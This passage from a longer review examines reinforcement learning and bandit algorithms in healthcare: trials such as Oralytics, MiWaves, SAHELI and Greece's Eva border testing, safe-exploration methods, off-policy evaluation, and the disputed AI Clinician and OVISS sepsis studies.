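The chronic pain trial is one of the stronger results, and it concerns saving labour as much as improving health. *Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette et al., 2022) studied 278 American veterans with chronic back pain. One group received the usual treatment, ten weekly 45-minute phone sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change how they think about and cope with pain. In the other group, a learning system recommended each week either a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message from a therapist. The system learned during the trial from patients' daily reports of their step counts and how much pain interfered with their lives. The researchers put more patients in this group to give the system more data to learn from.

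The trial mainly tested whether treatment with the learning system was worse than standard therapy by more than a preset margin, and it was not. After three months, the group with the learning system scored 0.72 points better on a disability scale from 0 to 24, with a confidence interval from 2.06 points better to 0.62 points worse. After six months, 37% of this group had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability, compared with 19% of the standard therapy group. The system used less than half as much therapist time. Of its patients, 82% completed all ten weeks, compared with 57% in standard therapy, although a week is easier to complete when it consists of a recorded message.

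Unlike REINFORCE, this trial compared the system with a real alternative treatment. But it tested the system as part of a package that included daily automated calls, step counting and shorter sessions. A fixed schedule that gave everyone a few long calls and then short ones might have saved as much time with equally good results. The trial had no such group, so we can't tell how much the learning contributed.

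The same team used a similar system for people at risk of misusing opioid painkillers. *An Automatically Adaptive Digital Health Intervention to Decrease Opioid-Related Risk* (Piette, Thomas and colleagues, 2023) followed 228 patients for 12 weeks each after visits to emergency departments. The system, PowerED, used an upper-confidence-bound method to choose among a short recorded call, a longer recorded call and a 20-minute talk with a counsellor. It started with equal probabilities for the three options and aimed to lower a risk score based on patients' own reports. When a counsellor and a recording seemed equally good, it chose the recording.

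Counsellor calls fell from 33.5% of sessions in the first five weeks to 16.4% after week 125, while risk scores improved more for patients who joined later. Piette and colleagues interpret this as the system learning. But their analysis left out the trial's usual-care group, and recruitment moved from the emergency department to the telephone during the pandemic, so later patients may have differed from earlier ones. The score also depended on honest reporting, because a patient who reported taking no opioid pills automatically got the best score. A fifth of patients asked for fewer automated calls and got them.

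These two systems fall between personalisation and allocation. They made decisions for each patient separately, without ranking patients against one another. But in the University of Michigan's *AI could help patients with chronic pain avoid opioids*, Piette says the purpose is to give each person as much attention as they need without using scarce resources on those who don't benefit. A clinic could use the saved hours to treat more people, or it could employ fewer therapists.

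In *Psychological, economic, and ethical factors in human feedback*, Albers, Melo and colleagues (2025) imagine a coach who can write each day to only about 60 of 166 people preparing to quit smoking, so messaging some means leaving out others. They gathered data from 679 smokers and vapers who used a chatbot for up to five sessions and had a 20% chance of receiving a message from a human coach after each one. People who had received a message earlier put somewhat more effort into their exercises than those who had not, but were about equally likely to return for the next session.

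Albers and colleagues then used simulations to find the policy that would produce the most effort. It favoured people who were already doing well and wanted feedback, and gave none to some people who cared a lot about preparing but lacked confidence. This policy did not affect which messages participants received, but the result shows how a system can pass over people who are struggling even if nobody designed it to.

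### Calls to mothers and tests at borders

ARMMAN, an Indian non-profit organisation, sends free recorded health messages to pregnant women and new mothers. Many stop listening, and staff can phone only a small share to encourage them to continue. ARMMAN and Google researchers developed a system, now called SAHELI, that picks whom to phone each week. It treats the problem as a *restless bandit*, in which each mother may start or stop listening whether or not anyone calls her. The system uses earlier participants' records to predict, from a mother's characteristics, how likely she is to start or stop listening with and without a call. It then ranks mothers by how much a call now would add to future listening, and staff make the calls.

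Mate and colleagues (2022), in *Field Study in Deploying Restless Multi-Armed Bandits*, tested this approach for seven weeks on 23,003 mothers in three groups. The system chose whom to call in one group, the second was called in a fixed rotation, and the third got no such calls. The system's choices reduced the loss of listeners by about 30% compared with no such calls, while the rotation made no clear difference. Including the rotation group is useful because it separates the benefit of choosing whom to call from the benefit of calling at all. However, the policy was trained beforehand, so the trial supports using a learned policy but did not test one that keeps learning during use.

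Listening to the calls also does not necessarily improve health. Dasgupta and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Listenership* that the targeted calls also improved mothers' knowledge and some behaviours, such as taking iron or calcium supplements after birth. These outcomes are closer to the programme's purpose than listening is, but they do not show that illnesses or deaths fell.

Greece used a system that did learn while in use. In the summer of 2020, it reopened to tourists with far too few COVID tests for everyone arriving. *Efficient and targeted COVID-19 border testing via reinforcement learning* (Bastani et al., 2021) describes Eva, which selected travellers for testing at all the country's borders from August to the start of November. Eva grouped travellers by origin, age and sex, and used recent test results to estimate how common infection was in each group. It allocated most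 tests to groups where infection seemed likely and some to groups with little recent data, because an outbreak in an untested group could go unnoticed. Officials also used its estimates to help decide which countries' travellers had to bring a negative test.

Bastani and colleagues estimate that Eva found 1.85 times as many infected travellers without symptoms as random testing would have, and 1.25 to 1.45 times as many as testing based on countries' published infection figures would have. Greece did not run these alternatives alongside Eva, so the researchers modelled what the alternatives would have found, partly by reweighting Eva's test results. Chance is unlikely to explain the advantage over random testing, because the advantage was large and so was the number of tests. It is harder to know how many infections Eva prevented inside Greece, because that depends on what the infected travellers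 would have done after crossing the border.

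## How can harm be prevented while the system learns?

In most of the health trials described so far, a bad choice by the system meant a useless text message or a short call where a long one would have helped. Where a bad choice can injure someone, designers need stronger safeguards. They can limit expected harm, require the system to do nearly as well as existing practice, restrict what it may do, and monitor it with a simpler policy ready to take over. Mathematicians have proved many results about harm limits and comparisons with existing practice. The two trials with the most published detail about their safeguards, Oralytics and MiWaves, relied mainly on restricting the system's actions and monitoring it.

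### Putting a price on harm

A *constrained Markov decision process* is a Markov decision process in which each action has a cost as well as a reward. The designer sets a limit, d, and the system has to solve this problem:

maximise expected reward, subject to expected cost ≤ d

The cost could be the number of patients who opt out of all messages, or the number who have a bad reaction to a drug. There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

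The usual solution, the *Lagrangian method*, turns the limit into a price, λ (lambda). The system looks for the policy with the highest value of

expected reward − λ × (expected cost − d)

and after each round of learning it adjusts the price:

new λ = old λ + η × (expected cost − d), but never below zero

Here η sets the size of each adjustment to the penalty. The penalty rises if the cost was over the limit, which makes harmful actions less attractive, and falls if the cost was under it. The designer only has to choose the limit, and the method searches for the penalty.

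Suppose a clinic has a blunt reminder that works for 60% of patients but makes 4% opt out, and a polite one that works for 50% and makes 1% opt out. The limit on opt-outs is 2%. The best policy within the limit sends the blunt reminder to a random third of patients and the polite one to the rest, which gives 53.3% successes and exactly 2% opt-outs. But the simplest version of the method never settles on this policy. When λ, the penalty on opt-outs, is below about 3.3, the blunt reminder scores higher and everyone gets it, so opt-outs reach 4% and λ rises. When λ is above 3.3, everyone gets the polite one, and λ falls half as fast as it rose. In the long run, one round in three uses the blunt reminder, so the averages match those of the best policy, but the opt-out rate in the blunt rounds is twice the limit.

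Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) call this problem "error cancellations" in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. Most guarantees for such methods add up the violations over all rounds and let cautious rounds offset harmful ones, so a system can have zero regret and still be unsafe every second round. Their algorithm dampens the swings by adding a bonus for keeping the policy random and a term that pulls the penalty on violations back towards zero. They prove that the average violation per round then shrinks towards zero, even if cautious rounds can't offset harmful ones, but early rounds can still break the limit. The proof covers only problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, and it assumes that some policy stays strictly within all the limits. They tested the algorithm only in simulations of simple environments.

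The swings may not matter much for reminders, since the same number of patients opt out either way. They matter much more if each round is a dose for the same patient, because a cautious dose tomorrow does not undo the harm from an overdose today.

### A limit that holds only on average

Even a policy that has stopped oscillating can meet an overall limit while seriously harming one group. Suppose a hospital lets a system choose drug doses and allows serious adverse events in at most 1% of patients. The rate is 8% for a tenth of the patients and 0.2% for the rest. Among 10,000 patients, 80 of the 1,000 in the first group and 18 of the other 9,000 have serious adverse events. The overall rate is 0.98%, which is within the limit.

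The system can also reach this outcome by doing exactly what its designers asked. The low rate among the nine-tenths allows a rate of up to 8.2% in the remaining tenth. If aggressive doses earn more reward in that group, a system that maximises reward will give them, even if the group's rate rises as high as 8.2%.

The hospital could remedy this by setting a separate limit for each group, which the method of Müller and colleagues allows. But it would have to know which groups matter, record who belongs to them and have enough patients in each. In a trial with 300 patients, 30 of them vulnerable, there is about an 8% chance that no vulnerable patient has an adverse event. To be 95% confident that a group's adverse event rate is below 1%, the hospital would need about 300 patients from that group without an event. It would also have to decide which differences between groups are acceptable,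 which is a question of group fairness.

A constraint also protects only against harms that someone measures. *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2026) points out that a missing response to a message can be a sign of disengagement rather than a neutral outcome. If a clinic counts only formal opt-outs as harm, it misses patients who silently stop reading its messages. Adding more measures helps only with harms that the designers foresee.

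### Doing nearly as well as existing practice

*Conservative bandits* avoid having to list every harm by comparing the system's total reward with what existing practice would have earned. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, introduce the problem with a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point. After every number of choices t, the system must satisfy

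total expected reward so far ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t

where μ₀ is the average reward of existing practice, called the default, and α is the share that the company is willing to lose.

The amount by which the left side exceeds the right is the system's budget for exploration. The algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows.

1. For each action, compute an upper and a lower estimate of its average reward.
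2. Pick the action with the highest upper estimate, as an ordinary upper-confidence-bound method would.
3. Calculate what the budget would be after this choice if every alternative were only as good as its lower estimate.
4. If the result is not negative, take the action. Otherwise use the default, which adds to the budget.

Suppose a clinic's existing reminder works for 50% of patients and α is 10%. Each patient who gets it adds 0.05 to the budget. Trying a new reminder once uses up to 0.45, because it might never work. The clinic therefore sends the existing reminder to nine patients before it can try the new one on the tenth. With the simplest margins that Wu and colleagues propose and a 5% risk of error, a new reminder that works for 60% of patients needs about 100 trials before its lower estimate rises above zero. By then about 1,000 patients have gone through the system, more than many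 clinics have.

Wu and colleagues prove that this caution adds regret proportional to 1/α, apart from a slowly growing factor, and that no method can do much better in the worst case. If the clinic halves the loss it will accept, the extra regret roughly doubles. Wu and colleagues tested the algorithm only on simulated data.

The requirement applies to the running total, so it allows many bad choices in a row. After 1,000 patients on the existing reminder, the clinic has a budget of 50 successes and could send a reminder that never works to the next 111 patients without breaking the rule. A company can offset a bad week against earlier good ones, but these 111 patients gain nothing from the reminders that earlier patients received. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) extends the method to systems that see facts about each person, but it still compares totals.

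*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses a stricter rule, under which the expected reward of every single choice must reach the required share of the default's. This rules out the run of 111 useless reminders, but the system has to know that an action meets the requirement before trying it. The paper assumes that reward is a linear function of an action's known features, so the system can use results from one action to estimate the rewards of others. That assumption may be reasonable for small changes to a message, but it is much less so for a new drug.

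### What the proofs promise

Conservative UCB's guarantee holds with probability 1 − δ, where the designer chooses δ. If δ is 5%, a hospital group that runs 100 such systems could expect up to five of them to break the rule. Reducing δ from 5% to 0.1% widens the margin after 100 trials by only about 11%.

The assumptions behind that probability are a bigger problem. The main proof assumes that each action has a fixed average reward, which is false if patients get tired of a reminder. Wu and colleagues also prove a version for rewards that change in any way, but it has higher regret and still assumes that the default's reward is constant. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, discusses the same weakness in search and recommendation systems. There, "safe" means at least as good as the current policy, and existing guarantees fail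 if people don't click as the model assumes. Gupta proposes a method whose guarantee does not depend on a model of clicking.

Many guarantees also concern expected reward rather than what happens to people. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the requirement to the reward the system actually receives. This is harder when actions have lasting effects. For example, a patient who has had three weeks of bad treatment does not recover as soon as the old treatment resumes. According to *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020), going back to the default policy may not rebuild the budget at once, and a system can meet a condition on average reward while its actual results are poor.

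Designers can look for some of these problems in recorded data before the system starts learning. But a system that begins with no information can find out that a drug harms a group only by giving it to some of that group's members. A limit on harm that must hold from the first patient therefore requires knowledge from another source.

### Restricting what the system may do

Designers can use such knowledge to remove dangerous actions from the system's options. YouTube's system similarly explores only videos that it already rates highly. Trella, Nahum-Shani and colleagues (2024) note in *Monitoring Fidelity of Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Clinical Trials* that in drug trials, the patient's current condition restricts which actions the algorithm can choose. Such a rule works from the first patient and doesn't depend on averages, as long as experts know in advance what is dangerous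 and the software has correct information about the patient.

In Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, the learning algorithm chooses only whether to send a prompt. Participants get an electric toothbrush with sensors, and the algorithm, a form of Thompson sampling, makes this choice twice a day, an hour before they usually brush. A separate program picks the prompt at random from a prepared collection. The reward is based on how long participants brush, minus a penalty for prompting people who have recently had many prompts, especially if they are already brushing well. This penalty discourages harm as λ does, but the designers fixed its weight beforehand, so the weight does not rise if the burden on participants turns out to be too high.

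The algorithm also has to keep the probability of sending a prompt between 20% and 80%, so it can never be certain to send one or to withhold one. According to *Effective Monitoring of Online Decision-Making Algorithms in Digital Intervention Implementation* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024), the main purpose of these limits was to make the data more useful for answering scientific questions. The lower limit can work against a participant, because someone whom the algorithm rates as better off without prompts will still get about 28 of them over 140 decisions. This hardly matters for toothbrushing, but the same limit on a drug would mean giving people a treatment that the system expects to harm them.

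### Guidelines for the design stage

The team behind Oralytics published its approach before the trial, as Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Designing Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Digital Interventions*. Changing the algorithm during a preregistered trial can make the results invalid, so designers have to find its faults beforehand. The guidelines recommend judging each candidate algorithm on three things:

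- *Personalisation:* whether it chooses well for each user, including those with the worst results. One suggested measure is the 25th percentile of users' average rewards.
- *Computability:* whether it can run on time with the data, software and budget that the team will really have.
- *Stability:* whether it runs without constant human correction and performs well in several different simulated environments, for example with users who respond differently or lose interest.

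The Oralytics team preferred a contextual bandit to a full Markov decision process because 140 decisions per person seemed too few to learn the delayed effects of prompts to brush. The team also planned to count at most 180 seconds of brushing toward the reward, so that the algorithm could not increase its reward by getting people to brush for too long.

The simulations were seriously limited because their data came from 32 people who had never received prompts, so the team, including its health experts, had to guess how prompts would affect brushing. The team therefore ran tests in eight versions of the simulated environment. Such tests can show that an algorithm copes with a range of guesses, but not that the true effect falls within that range.

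### What went wrong in two trials

The main Oralytics trial ran from September 2023 to July 2024 with 79 participants, for 70 days each. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial*, describe three fallback methods that the software used automatically when something failed:

- Every morning the system made a schedule of prompts for the next 70 days. If the app could not get a new schedule, it used the last one.
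- If the system could not make a proper schedule, it decided on each prompt with a 50% chance.
- If data were missing or garbled, the algorithm left them out when it updated its policy.

The trial needed all three methods. The learning service went down twice, for two days each time, affecting 23 participants in one outage and 24 in the other, and their apps kept using old schedules. On three other occasions the service could not read its database, and up to five people got random schedules. These methods did not catch every problem. Staff noticed that only a few participants had any prompts scheduled, and found that another part of the software had sent out blank schedules. An engineering error also made the data of seven participants unusable.

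In 2024, 122 people each used MiWaves, an app to help people aged 18 to 25 use less cannabis, for 30 days. On the first day, staff removed some fraudulent participants, but nobody updated the learning algorithm to reflect this. The algorithm then gave some participants decisions meant for others. The developers fixed the error within a day. The cloud computer also ran out of memory twice.

*Effective monitoring of online AI decision-making algorithms in just-in-time adaptive interventions* (Trella, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) draws on both trials to recommend sorting possible problems by severity before a system starts. Red problems compromise people's experience or the usefulness of the data and need immediate attention, yellow ones prevent the algorithm from learning or choosing properly, and green ones mainly need documenting. A good fallback can turn a red problem into a yellow one. But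 staff can discover some red problems, such as too many prompts in a week, only after they happen.

Both trials checked for unreasonable numbers of prompts, and neither found any. This is puzzling for MiWaves, whose published rules raise an alert if someone gets a prompt at more than 80% or fewer than 20% of decision points in a week. Even if every decision were a fair coin toss, chance should have produced about six such weeks among 122 people over four weeks. The team may have used a different rule from the published one.

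Trella and colleagues define failures of learning as technical ones, such as malformed data, and explicitly exclude problems like a bad starting point or a change in the population. This kind of monitoring might therefore miss an algorithm that runs without technical errors but learns a bad policy. The worry is realistic, because when the Oralytics team reran the trial in simulation, they found that chance could easily produce one apparent discovery about when prompts help, although two others held up.

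The trials show that fallbacks can keep a service running, but they don't show how much harm monitoring prevented, because every participant got the monitored system. The fallbacks are also suited to decisions with low stakes. Tossing a coin is a reasonable way to decide whether to remind someone to brush their teeth, but it would be dangerous for choosing an insulin dose.

### SAFE_DTx

For higher-stakes decisions, *SAFE_DTx* (Rim, 2026) proposes a design for software that treats illness. One module predicts how the patient will respond in the short term to each possible exercise or message, and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. Another removes every option that breaks rules set by medical experts, then picks the best of the rest. If confidence is too low, the system switches to the lowest-risk treatment and alerts a clinician. If the patient reports suicidal thoughts, the system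 may only call for human help.

Rim tested SAFE_DTx only in simulation, with 100 virtual patients with depression over 56 days and 50 runs per strategy. SAFE_DTx never crossed the predefined safety thresholds, and the virtual patients completed 89% of their daily exercises. A strategy with no safety rules caused adverse events in more than half of its runs, and a fixed schedule was safe but less effective.

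The result is less impressive than it sounds because the simulation produced adverse events when treatment was too frequent or intense, which is what safety rules of this kind are meant to prevent. The strategy without rules also ignored the patient's current state, so it was easy to outperform. Rim says that the results only illustrate the design and are not evidence of clinical effectiveness. It is harder to know whether experts can write rules that cover the ways real patients get worse.

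### Compared with human practice

Defenders of these systems can reply that human decision-makers also harm people, and seldom state a limit on that harm. Few clinics have decided what share of patients they may drive away with badly worded reminders, and a doctor choosing between two drugs does not calculate the probability of breaking a safety constraint. If a system causes adverse events in 0.98% of patients and the doctors it replaces caused them in 2%, rejecting it for lacking a perfect guarantee would harm more patients.

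This is a good argument against demanding zero harm, and a written limit at least gives outsiders something to check. But the argument only works if someone has measured the harm under existing practice, and often nobody has. The errors may also be distributed differently, because ten doctors will tend to make different mistakes, while one policy can make the same mistake with every patient of a certain kind. However, developers can correct one policy everywhere at once, as they did in MiWaves, which is much easier than changing ten doctors' habits.

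Existing practice can also be a poor standard. If doctors already caused adverse events in 8% of a vulnerable group, a system that caused them at the same rate would count as safe under any rule that only requires it to do no worse than the doctors.

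## Can a policy be judged before it acts on people?

A hospital considering a new dosing policy would want to know whether it beats current practice before any patient gets a dose. *Off-policy evaluation* uses data recorded under one policy to estimate how another would perform. It works fairly well when each person gets a single decision and the records include the old policy's probabilities. It is much less reliable for a long series of treatments that doctors chose for reasons they did not write down. Researchers have nevertheless used it to argue that a computer could treat sepsis better than doctors.

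### Three estimates

The clinic with two reminders shows how the main methods differ. In its log of 1,000 people, the better reminder worked for 50 of the 100 who got it and the other for 270 of the remaining 900, so the old policy succeeded 32% of the time. The new policy would send the better reminder to 80% of people, which gives it a true success rate of 46%.

The *model-based estimate* starts with a model, fitted to the log, that predicts the reward of each action for each person. It then averages the predictions over the actions the new policy would take:

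model-based estimate = average over people of Σₐ π(a|x) × r̂(x, a)

Here x is what the clinic knows about the person, π(a|x) is the probability that the new policy takes action a, r̂(x, a) is the predicted reward, and Σₐ is the sum over all actions. The model must be accurate for the actions the new policy favours, which may be ones the old policy rarely took.

The *importance-weighted estimate* needs no model:

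importance-weighted estimate = average over people of w × r

Here r is the recorded reward and w is the importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of the action divided by the old policy's. The old policy's probabilities must be correct, and they must be above zero for every action the new policy might take.

The *doubly robust estimate* begins with the model's prediction and uses the weights to correct its errors:

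doubly robust estimate = average over people of [ Σₐ π(a|x) × r̂(x, a) + w × (r − r̂(x, action taken)) ]

Suppose the clinic's model wrongly predicts that the better reminder works for 40% of people, not 50%. Or suppose a software fault records the probability of sending it as 20% when it was really 10%, which halves its weight from 8 to 4. The three methods then give these success rates for the new policy:

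| | Model-based | Importance-weighted | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong model, right probabilities | 38% | 46% | 46% |
| Right model, wrong probabilities | 46% | 27% | 46% |
| Both wrong | 38% | 27% | 42% |

The doubly robust estimate is correct if either the model or the set of probabilities is correct. This helps a clinic whose software chose the reminders. It helps less in a hospital, because the model and the probabilities both come from the same records. If doctors gave a drug mainly to patients who looked grey and clammy, and nobody recorded how the patients looked, both will be wrong.

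### Ten decisions in a row

When a patient gets a series of treatments, the importance weight of the whole history is the product of the weights at each step. Suppose a new policy always picks one definite treatment and agrees with the doctors half the time at each of ten steps. A patient's history gets a nonzero weight only if the doctors did what the policy would have done all ten times. The chance of that is (1/2)¹⁰, or one in 1,024, so a database of 20,000 patients contains about 20 usable histories. If six of those 20 patients died, the 95% confidence interval for the policy's death rate would run from about 12% to 54%.

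If the policy agreed with the doctors 90% of the time at each step, about 7,000 histories would match. Off-policy evaluation therefore works best for policies close to current practice. Policies that depart radically from it could do the most good or the most harm, but the records contain very little evidence about them.

Statisticians have ways to reduce the problem, but each has a limitation. One is to weight each reward only by the decisions that came before it, as Matveev and colleagues do for music sessions. This helps when rewards arrive along the way, but not when the only reward is whether the patient survives. Another is *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of people. This keeps the estimate within the range of observed outcomes, but makes it biased in small samples. If only one history matches, the estimate equals that patient's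 outcome. The doubly robust method also has a version for sequences, but when few histories match, there is little data to correct the model.

The choice of method can matter a lot, as the widely differing estimates for Matveev and colleagues' music system show.

### Simulated people

A model of how people respond can also produce simulated people, and designers can test a policy on them for as long as they like. The great advantage of simulated people is that the experimenter knows the truth about them. Jeunen and Ustimenko (2024), in *Δ-OPE*, ran simulated recommendation experiments 1,000 times to see how close different estimation methods came to the true difference between two policies, which they could not have known on a live service. Simulations also let designers test overdoses and equipment failures without hurting anybody.

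Simulated people are more likely to mislead when designers use them to search for the best policy. Suppose a clinic has 100 new messages that all work for exactly 50% of patients, and its simulator predicts each success rate with a random error that is typically about 5 percentage points. The message with the highest prediction will appear to work for about 62% of patients. The clinic will expect a gain of 12 points that doesn't exist, because it has picked the message that the simulator overrates most. Simulating more patients won't fix this if they all come from the same faulty model.

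Matveev and colleagues train a model of listeners' feedback, use it to simulate the rest of a session, and pick the track with the best predicted outcome. More computing time for these simulations led to higher predicted rewards. One would expect this even if the model were inaccurate, so it is weak evidence that real listeners would be happier.

Jeunen and Ustimenko likewise warn that simulated users may not behave like real ones. I would trust a good simulator more to reject a policy than to approve one. If a dosing policy harms simulated patients whom doctors consider realistic, it probably shouldn't be tested on real patients, but good results in simulation are weak evidence that it is safe.

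### Releasing a policy only with a margin

Estimates from records can be wrong by chance, so a cautious organisation can calculate a lower confidence bound on the new policy's performance and release the policy only if that bound is above the old policy's performance.

For the clinic, the usual approximate formula gives a lower 95% bound of about 37%, which is above the old policy's 32%, so the clinic would release the new policy. With 300 records in the same proportions, the bound would fall to about 30%, and the clinic would keep the old policy even though the new one is much better.

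The approximate formula can fail when a few people have very large weights. A stricter bound holds whatever the distribution of rewards:

lower bound = estimate − b × √( ln(1/δ) / 2n )

Here b is the largest possible weighted reward (8 for the clinic), δ is the accepted risk of error and n is the number of records. With 1,000 records the formula gives only 15%, and the clinic would need about 4,900 records before it could release the policy. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) presents methods that need less data and let the user choose both the required performance and the accepted risk.

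It can also help to estimate the difference between the two policies directly. In Jeunen and Ustimenko's method, each recorded reward gets the weight

(probability under the new policy − probability under the current policy) / probability under the policy that produced the data

If the new and current policies usually choose the same action, most of the random errors in their estimates cancel out and the margin shrinks. The clinic's two policies are so different that the lower bound on the improvement rises only from 5 points to 5.6.

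Jeunen and Ustimenko also trained a policy to maximise such a lower bound and tested it for two weeks on 14.8 million users of a short-video platform. The reward the policy was trained to increase rose by 0.14% to 0.32%, but the number of users who kept coming back did not detectably change. The bound applies only to outcomes that the designers included in the reward. Gupta uses a similar bound for search rankings, and it matters most when there are few clicks to learn from.

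### Algorithms that can return no answer

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines*, extended this approach to harms that the reward does not measure. They call their methods *Seldonian algorithms*, after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. A typical one works as follows.

1. The user defines a measure g of the unwanted behaviour, so that g is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and chooses an accepted risk δ. For example, g could be the rate of dangerously low blood sugar under the new policy minus the rate under the old one.
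2. The algorithm splits the data into two parts and uses one part to find a promising policy.
3. It uses the other part to calculate an upper confidence bound on g for that policy.
4. If the bound is zero or lower, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

The algorithm then has a probability of at most δ of returning an unacceptable policy, if its statistical assumptions hold. Thomas and colleagues applied the method to insulin dosing for simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, requiring that the policy not make low blood sugar more common.

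A Seldonian algorithm chooses one policy, then tests its safety on separate data, which limits the chance that an unsafe policy passes by luck. If someone instead tested 100 slightly unsafe policies, each with a 5% chance of passing by luck, about five would pass. The protection from separate data weakens each time a team gets "No Solution Found", adjusts something and tries again on the same data.

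An algorithm that can return no policy is less misleading than one that always recommends something. But getting no policy doesn't mean that no safe one exists, because there may be too little data to identify it. The hospital is also left with its existing practice when this happens, and that practice may never have been tested for safety. The guarantee assumes that future patients will resemble those in the records and that the records are good enough to estimate g. For sepsis, the main dispute has been over the second assumption.

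### The AI Clinician

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Besides treating the infection, doctors support blood pressure with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels. It is often unclear how much of each to give and when.

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, tried to learn how to treat sepsis from the records of 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston hospital. They tested the resulting policy on 79,073 admissions at 128 other American hospitals. They reduced 48 facts about each patient to one of 750 states. Every four hours, the policy chose one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. In training, it received a reward of +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not.

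Komorowski and colleagues trained 500 candidate policies and kept the one with the highest lower confidence bound on estimated value. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors had given. Its value, as estimated by off-policy evaluation, was reliably higher than that of the doctors' treatment. In the second set of hospitals, death rates were lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the AI Clinician recommended.

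Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues had already warned about such evidence in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), which they followed with *Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019). In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues questioned whether the treatments the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients made medical sense.

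One of the critics' concerns was the small number of patient histories in which the doctors' decisions all matched the policy's. With a decision every four hours, a patient has 18 decisions over three days. Even if the policy agreed with the doctors 80% of the time at each decision, a high rate with 25 options, only about 300 of 17,083 such histories would match throughout.

Unrecorded reasons for treatment are probably a more serious problem, because more data would not solve it. Doctors give more vasopressor to patients who seem to be getting worse, and they don't record everything they notice. This also undermines the finding that patients did best when their doses matched the recommendations. A policy of never giving vasopressors could pass the same test, because the patients whose doctors gave none were mostly less ill.

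Critics also questioned the use of 90-day survival as the reward. Survival matters most to patients, but a single outcome after 90 days is weak evidence of which of many doses helped. It also depends on what happened after the patient left intensive care.

The AI Clinician's developers later examined its safety more directly in *Assuring the Safety of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022). They defined four kinds of hazardous decision and found in patient records that the AI Clinician recommended three of them less often than doctors made them, with no significant difference for the fourth. They then changed the reward to penalise such decisions and trained a safer version. These results answer some worries about absurd recommendations, but they don't show that patients would live longer.

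### When to start vasopressin

*Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), known as OVISS, studied the narrower question of when to add a second drug in septic shock, which is sepsis with dangerously low blood pressure. Doctors usually start with the vasopressor norepinephrine and may then add another, vasopressin. The study used records from 3,608 patients in California to learn a rule that decides each hour whether to start vasopressin, then tested the rule on 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals.

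The rule would have started vasopressin in 87% of these patients, whereas doctors started it in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37). Weighted importance sampling estimated better results for the rule than for the doctors' decisions. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when care in a given hour matched the rule than when it did not (95% confidence interval 9% to 27% lower).

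The study included many patients, but few were treated as the rule advised. Of the 2,362 patients who received vasopressin and for whom the rule also recommended it at some point, only 338 started it in the hour the rule recommended. The result was no longer statistically significant when Kalimouttou and colleagues used two-hour steps, gave every part of the reward the same weight, or lowered the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.95.

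OVISS also shows how hard it is to improve on a reward that counts only survival. Its reward combined death with hourly changes in blood pressure, organ function, norepinephrine dose and lactate, a sign of poor oxygen supply. Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC's of AI*, give the penalty for death as 20 points and the reward for a reduction in norepinephrine as 1 point. Without discounting, 20 such reductions would cancel out a death. By raising blood pressure, vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, so a rule that starts it early could earn a high reward without preventing any deaths.

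Murray and colleagues also criticise the simple rules that OVISS used for comparison. One called for vasopressin only when norepinephrine exceeded 0.7 micrograms per kilogram per minute, although some doctors add it at 0.25. So it is unclear whether the learned rule is better than a sensible fixed threshold.

The records did not include the source of the infection or when doctors brought it under control, and Murray and colleagues note that the records also lacked information on antibiotics. An unrecorded factor linked to both the treatment and survival, by about 46% each, could explain the whole result. Good care in general might be such a factor. Kalimouttou and colleagues acknowledge that doctors who start vasopressin early may also watch the patient more closely. In CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality*, the critical care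 doctor Natalie Achamallah cautioned that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians do.

### A randomised trial

When OVISS appeared, a large trial of early vasopressin was already under way at 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan* (Peltan, Groat and colleagues, 2025) describes its design. Each hospital alternated monthly between two recommendations: add vasopressin when the dose of other vasopressors reaches 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, or wait until it reaches 0.4. The first recommendation was chosen at random. Doctors could depart from the recommendation for any patient.

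The VASSPR trial included 3,959 adults. According to Europa Press' *Administrar antes un medicamento para el choque séptico no mejora la supervivencia* (2026), survival over 28 days was similar in both groups, as were time out of hospital and other measures of recovery. Cardiogenic shock, in which the heart pumps too little blood, was slightly more common with early treatment. Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) also reports no benefit from starting early.

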